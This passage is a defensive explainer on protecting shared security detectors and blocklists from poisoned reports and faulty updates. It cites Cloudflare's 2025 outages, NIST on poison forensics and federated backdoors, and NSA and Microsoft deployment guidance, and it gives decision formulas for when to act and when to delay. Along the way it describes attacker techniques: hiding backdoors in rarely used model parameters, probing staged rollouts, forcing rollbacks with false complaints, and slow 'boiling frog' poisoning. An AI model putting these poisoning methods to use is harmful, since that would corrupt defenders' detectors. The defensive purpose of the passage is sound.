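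Cloudflare estimates that it carries traffic for about 20% of websites (Krebs on Security, 2025). It learned a similar lesson from a machine-learning model that scores each web request to help customers decide whether to block it as automated. A file listing the traits the model examines goes out to the whole network every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). On 18 November 2025, a database change filled this file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 traits, but the new file exceeded the limit of 200 in the software that carried customers' traffic, and that software began to fail.

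Some customers were on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. An attacker who could influence such a file might try to cause the same result.

Cloudflare (2026) now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and withdraws them automatically if problems appear. A server that receives a file it can't read keeps using the previous one. The company expects that the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. However, Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change it had made as part of this programme.

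Staged release can also let attackers test a new rule before it reaches everyone. For one of its services, Cloudflare updates free customers first, so an attacker could open a free account, check whether the rule detects their tools and, if it does, attack customers who haven't received it yet. Choosing the first group at random would make this harder, but might expose critical systems to a faulty rule.

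### Removing everything that came from a bad report

If the false payroll report gets past every check, the group has to undo its effects once someone notices the mistake. Deleting the blocklist entry is not enough, because the detector may have trained on the report, an agent may have saved a lesson from it, and another organisation may have copied the entry. The group therefore needs a record of what each item came from.

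NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the training examples responsible. The group could then search its records for everything else that used those examples. Removal means something different for each kind of item it finds.

| Item derived from the report | How to remove its influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist entry | Delete it and notify everyone who downloaded it | Copies outside the group may remain |
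| Detector trained on pooled records | Retrain without the report | Computing time |
| Jointly trained detector | Return to the model from before the bad update and repeat the later rounds | All members must take part again |
| Agent's lesson | Delete it and reconsider any lessons that cite it | Some sound conclusions may go too |

The jointly trained detector is the hardest to repair, because honest members based their later updates on a model that already contained the bad update. Excluding the attacker may be enough. According to NIST, most backdoors fade if the compromised participants no longer take part regularly, but they last longer if the attacker hides them in the parameters that the model uses least. If the group has trained separate models on subsets of pooled records, it can retrain only the model that learned from the false report.

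During the November outage, Cloudflare's database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Staff therefore had to stop the database from producing new files before restoring an old one. A group would have the same problem if it deleted a false report while the compromised company was still submitting others.

Slow poisoning makes it hard to choose which version to restore, because no single update marks where things went wrong. Restoring a much older version also removes protection against recent attacks. An attacker could also abuse the rollback itself. If the software automatically withdraws a rule after many complaints, a malicious member could complain about a good rule until it is withdrawn. The group should therefore require evidence for withdrawing a rule as well as for introducing one.

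### Matching the evidence to the action

A false alert costs an analyst a few minutes, while a false block may stop twenty companies from paying their staff. The group should therefore act on weak evidence when a mistake would do little harm, and demand more when it would do a lot. If $p$ is the probability that the target is hostile, $L$ the harm that the action prevents if it is, and $D$ the harm that the action causes if it isn't, acting is worthwhile on average when

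$$pL > (1-p)D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{D}{D+L}.$$

The table gives invented values for the payroll provider.

| Action | Harm if the provider is innocent | Harm prevented if it is hostile | Probability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert an analyst | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Block it for an hour | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Block it at all companies indefinitely | 900 | 100 | 90% |

In the earlier example with 10,000 addresses, an accusation from one source was correct 8% of the time, which is enough for an alert. Agreement between two of three independent sources would justify blocking the server for an hour. If all three agreed, the accusation would be correct 88% of the time, which is not quite enough to justify an indefinite block. Agreement from a fourth independent source would raise that to about 98.5%. The payroll report has one real source, so an analyst would receive an alert and could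 phone the provider.

An attacker can still overwhelm the analysts with alerts by sending many easily made false reports. They could also trigger a one-hour block when the companies are paying their staff, or renew it every hour with a new report. Limiting the number of automatic blocks and renewals would reduce the damage, but could leave the group exposed during a large attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) distinguishes SIEM platforms, which collect and analyse logs, from SOAR platforms, which also respond automatically. As quoted by the security vendor ContraForce in *How MSSPs Can Implement the New CISA Guidance for SIEM and SOAR*, the guidance warns that a poorly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and try to isolate it. An attacker can deliberately cause the same mistake even if the platform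 is well configured.

### How long a warning can wait

Every check delays the warning, and companies share warnings because attacks move fast. If the number of victims doubles every hour, a six-hour delay multiplies it by 64. Whether a check is worth the wait depends on how many false warnings it catches and how much harm they would do. Let $f$ be the share of warnings that are false, $q$ the share of those that the check catches, and $H$ the number of computers a false warning would cut off. If an attack compromises $v$ computers an hour, the check takes $d$ hours, and a compromised computer is $k$ times as bad as a disconnected one, the check is worthwhile when

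$$f\,q\,H > (1-f)\,k\,v\,d.$$

Suppose one warning in 100 is false and would cut off 10,000 computers, and a one-hour check catches 80% of false warnings. On average, the check keeps 80 computers connected per warning. If a real attack compromises 10 computers an hour, and each compromised computer counts as five disconnected ones, the delay does about as much harm as disconnecting 50 computers, so the check is worthwhile. If the attack compromises 100 computers an hour, the harm equals disconnecting about 500, and it is better to block first.

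However, attackers can change $f$ by submitting more false reports. If the group skips its checks whenever an attack seems to be spreading fast, attackers can also avoid those checks by making a false report look like an outbreak.

Urgency can also lead honest companies into mistakes. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular web programming tool, when a change to its security systems stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company could send such changes to its whole network within seconds.

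Microsoft handles the conflict by limiting what a fast update can do. According to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, its Defender for Endpoint software gets new drivers once a month, after weeks of testing and a gradual release. New detection data can arrive several times a day, too often for the same process, so it goes through faster stages, starting with Microsoft's own devices. These updates cannot change the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the computer. Customers can delay them on critical servers.

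This makes a crash like CrowdStrike's less likely, but a false signature can still delete a harmless program without touching the kernel. A security group could apply the same principle to its actions by sending every signed report to analysts immediately, marked as unconfirmed, and letting firewalls block the address only after the slower checks. Microsoft's repairs in 2013 similarly restricted the signatures that its automated system could write from crafted files. An attack could still do its damage before an analyst reads the alert.

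### What the official guidance covers

The two main documents from 2025 complement each other. NIST's taxonomy explains which technical defences researchers have tried and how attackers get around them. The NSA guidance tells organisations how to handle data, but gives little evidence of how well each measure works against a determined attacker. Neither NIST's chapter on poisoning nor the NSA guidance says much about what should happen between training a model and acting on its verdict.

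| Measure | NIST's chapter on poisoning | NSA guidance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting who contributes | Access controls | Certification of data and model suppliers | Mostly advice, though VirusTotal has entry rules |
| Signed provenance | Recommended | Recommended in detail | Advice; cannot show that a report is true |
| Counting copies once | Not covered | Removal of duplicates, but not tied to confirmation | Joyce and colleagues' malware labelling tool does it |
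| Testing data and models | Many methods, with their weaknesses | Validation whenever new data or feedback enters | Tested in experiments; subtle attacks often pass |
| Staged release | Not covered | Not covered | In use against faults, not tested against poisoning |
| Removing derived items | Tracing an attack to its training examples | A ledger that helps identify the source | Tracing studied; complete removal across a group untested |
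| More evidence for drastic actions | Not covered | Not covered | Canale tested limits on a model's decisions in simulations |

The NSA's advice to validate a model whenever new data enters is particularly useful for systems that keep learning. NIST lists real poisoning attacks on such systems, including efforts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. In another case, attackers submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal so that detectors would misclassify it. The attackers relied on defenders updating their models with new samples.

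The NSA guidance could mislead a defender about gradual changes. It suggests that slow changes in a model's performance more likely come from data drift, the natural change in data over time, while abrupt changes more likely come from an attacker. That may be true of most changes, but an operator who mistook Rubinstein and colleagues' "boiling frog" attack for drift and retrained the detector on the poisoned traffic would have completed the attack.
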